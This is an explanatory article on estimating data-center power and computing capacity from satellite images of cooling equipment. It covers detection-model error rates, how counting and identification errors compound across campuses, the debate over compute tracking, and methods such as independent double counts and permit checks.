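A single accuracy figure could make either of two models, Grounding DINO and OWLv2, look much better than it is. With one wording of the request, Grounding DINO was right 92.6% of the time when it reported an object, but it found only 2,014 objects and missed 84,544, a detection rate of 2.3%. OWLv2 found more but produced 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection, so only about 31% of its reports were right.

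Grounding DINO also tended to merge neighboring objects, in one example drawing a single box around two basketball courts. OWLv2 separated the courts but added many false detections. A model that merged pairs of chillers in the same way could detect every unit and still report half the true number. These results don't measure accuracy on chillers, so anyone using such a model to count them would need to test it on sites with known totals.

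### How errors add up over a campus

Random counting errors become smaller relative to the total as the number of units grows. If a campus has 400 chillers and an analyst has a 10% chance of missing each one, the average count is 360, and most counts will be within 12 of that, or about 3%. For a single row of 40, the average is 36, and most counts will be within four, or about 11%.

The average shortfall of 10% remains, though. False detections may offset it, as they did in Athens, or an analyst who knows the usual miss rate can correct for it, here by dividing 360 by 0.9 to get the true total of 400.

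A wrong identification affects the estimate for every unit of that type. Suppose an analyst correctly counts 400 units but mistakes dry coolers for chillers, and each one removes half as much heat as the analyst assumed. The estimated cooling capacity is then twice the true value, regardless of the number of units.

We assume a 5% chance of misidentification throughout the next table and vary the number of units each decision covers. The typical spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far results usually fall from the average.

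| How the analyst identifies the 400 units | Average number wrong | Typical spread | Chance that none is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 20 | 4 | Almost zero |
| In ten rows of 40 | 20 | 28 | 60% |
| All at once | 20 | 87 | 95% |

The average error is the same in all three cases. An analyst who identifies all 400 units on a campus at once usually gets them all right, but one time in 20 gets them all wrong. Analysts normally work this way because operators install long rows of identical equipment. An accuracy test with 400 chillers from one campus therefore tests only a few identifications. A test with 40 chillers from each of ten campuses would be much more informative.

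Misses can also come in groups. A hall may hide a whole row of equipment when the image is taken at an angle, or a cloud may shadow part of a yard. These misses do not average out the way scattered ones do.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts about tracking computing power

In late 2024 Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main objection is that it is difficult to determine how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power the site consumes. The Federation replies that images cannot show chips indoors, but that analysts can use them to independently verify construction and visible equipment and to roughly estimate capacity.

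Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the site's owner and opening date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200 chips. Satellite images provide the power estimate and help establish the opening date, but the inferred chip type could be wrong if the company installed older chips or rented the building to someone else.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than a moderate counting error. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chip performance per watt. An analyst who assumes chips a year newer than the ones installed will therefore overestimate computing power by about 60%, even with an exact figure for electrical power. Missing a tenth of the chillers would change the estimate by only 10%.

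The evidence since 2024 favors the Federation's more modest claim about power. Epoch AI's comparisons suggest that visible cooling equipment can give a useful estimate of a site's power capacity, usually within a factor of 1.4. The comparisons do not measure actual consumption, so Heim and Pilz's objection still applies to estimates of how heavily an operator uses the site. The images are more useful for checking whether a declared 100 MW building exists than for determining how much its chips were used in a given month.

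### Practices that reduce error

Repeat images help most when they differ in ways that affect the count. An image from another direction may reveal a hidden row, whereas an analyst using a second image from the same angle may repeat the same mistake. Images taken during construction can show equipment before a roof or screen covers it. If the count changes, the analyst should re-examine the earlier image before reporting that new equipment has arrived.

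Comparing two analysts' independent counts can help estimate how many units both missed. Suppose one analyst marks 90 chillers, another marks 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The first analyst found 72 of the second's 80, or 90%. If the same share applies to the whole site, the first analyst's 90 chillers are 90% of the total, so there are about 100. The two lists contain 98 different chillers, which suggests that both analysts missed two. This calculation assumes that every mark is a real chiller and that the analysts miss units independently. If a hall blocks the view of another 20 chillers, both analysts will miss them and the estimate will be 20 too low.

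Analysts should work independently, then ask a third person to settle any differences. *AeroBelief* (2026) used this procedure to label aerial photographs. Two reviewers agreed on 218 of 226 initial judgments, or 96%. They agreed on all 159 judgments about randomly sampled photographs without the target, but on only 54 of the 62 judgments about whether a photograph showed all or part of it. Agreement on empty ground is similarly uninformative for equipment counts, so it is better to report how often analysts agreed about actual units.

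Permits offer a different kind of check because they can name the equipment and give its capacity. An analyst should count before reading the permit, since knowing that a company planned 24 chillers makes the analyst more likely to count 24. Permits also describe plans that may change. Epoch AI says that construction of Fairwater's second phase paused in January 2025, so an estimate based on the original schedule would have been too high.

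Sources that depend on one another count as one check, as when a news report repeats a company's power figure and a database copies the report. At Abilene, Epoch AI compared direct reports of power with estimates from the cooling equipment and the chips. It chose 147 MW per building, near the low end of its 139 to 190 MW range, because it considered that figure the most trustworthy and consistent with the others.

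An analyst should state confidence separately for the count and the identification. "24 units, possibly 23 to 25; 80% likely to be chillers, otherwise dry coolers" is more useful than "about 24 chillers", because a reader can calculate the capacity for both types. If the analyst records such statements and later checks them against permits or site visits, about eight in ten of the identifications given 80% confidence should prove correct. Publishing these records for enough different campuses would supply the error rate that is still missing.
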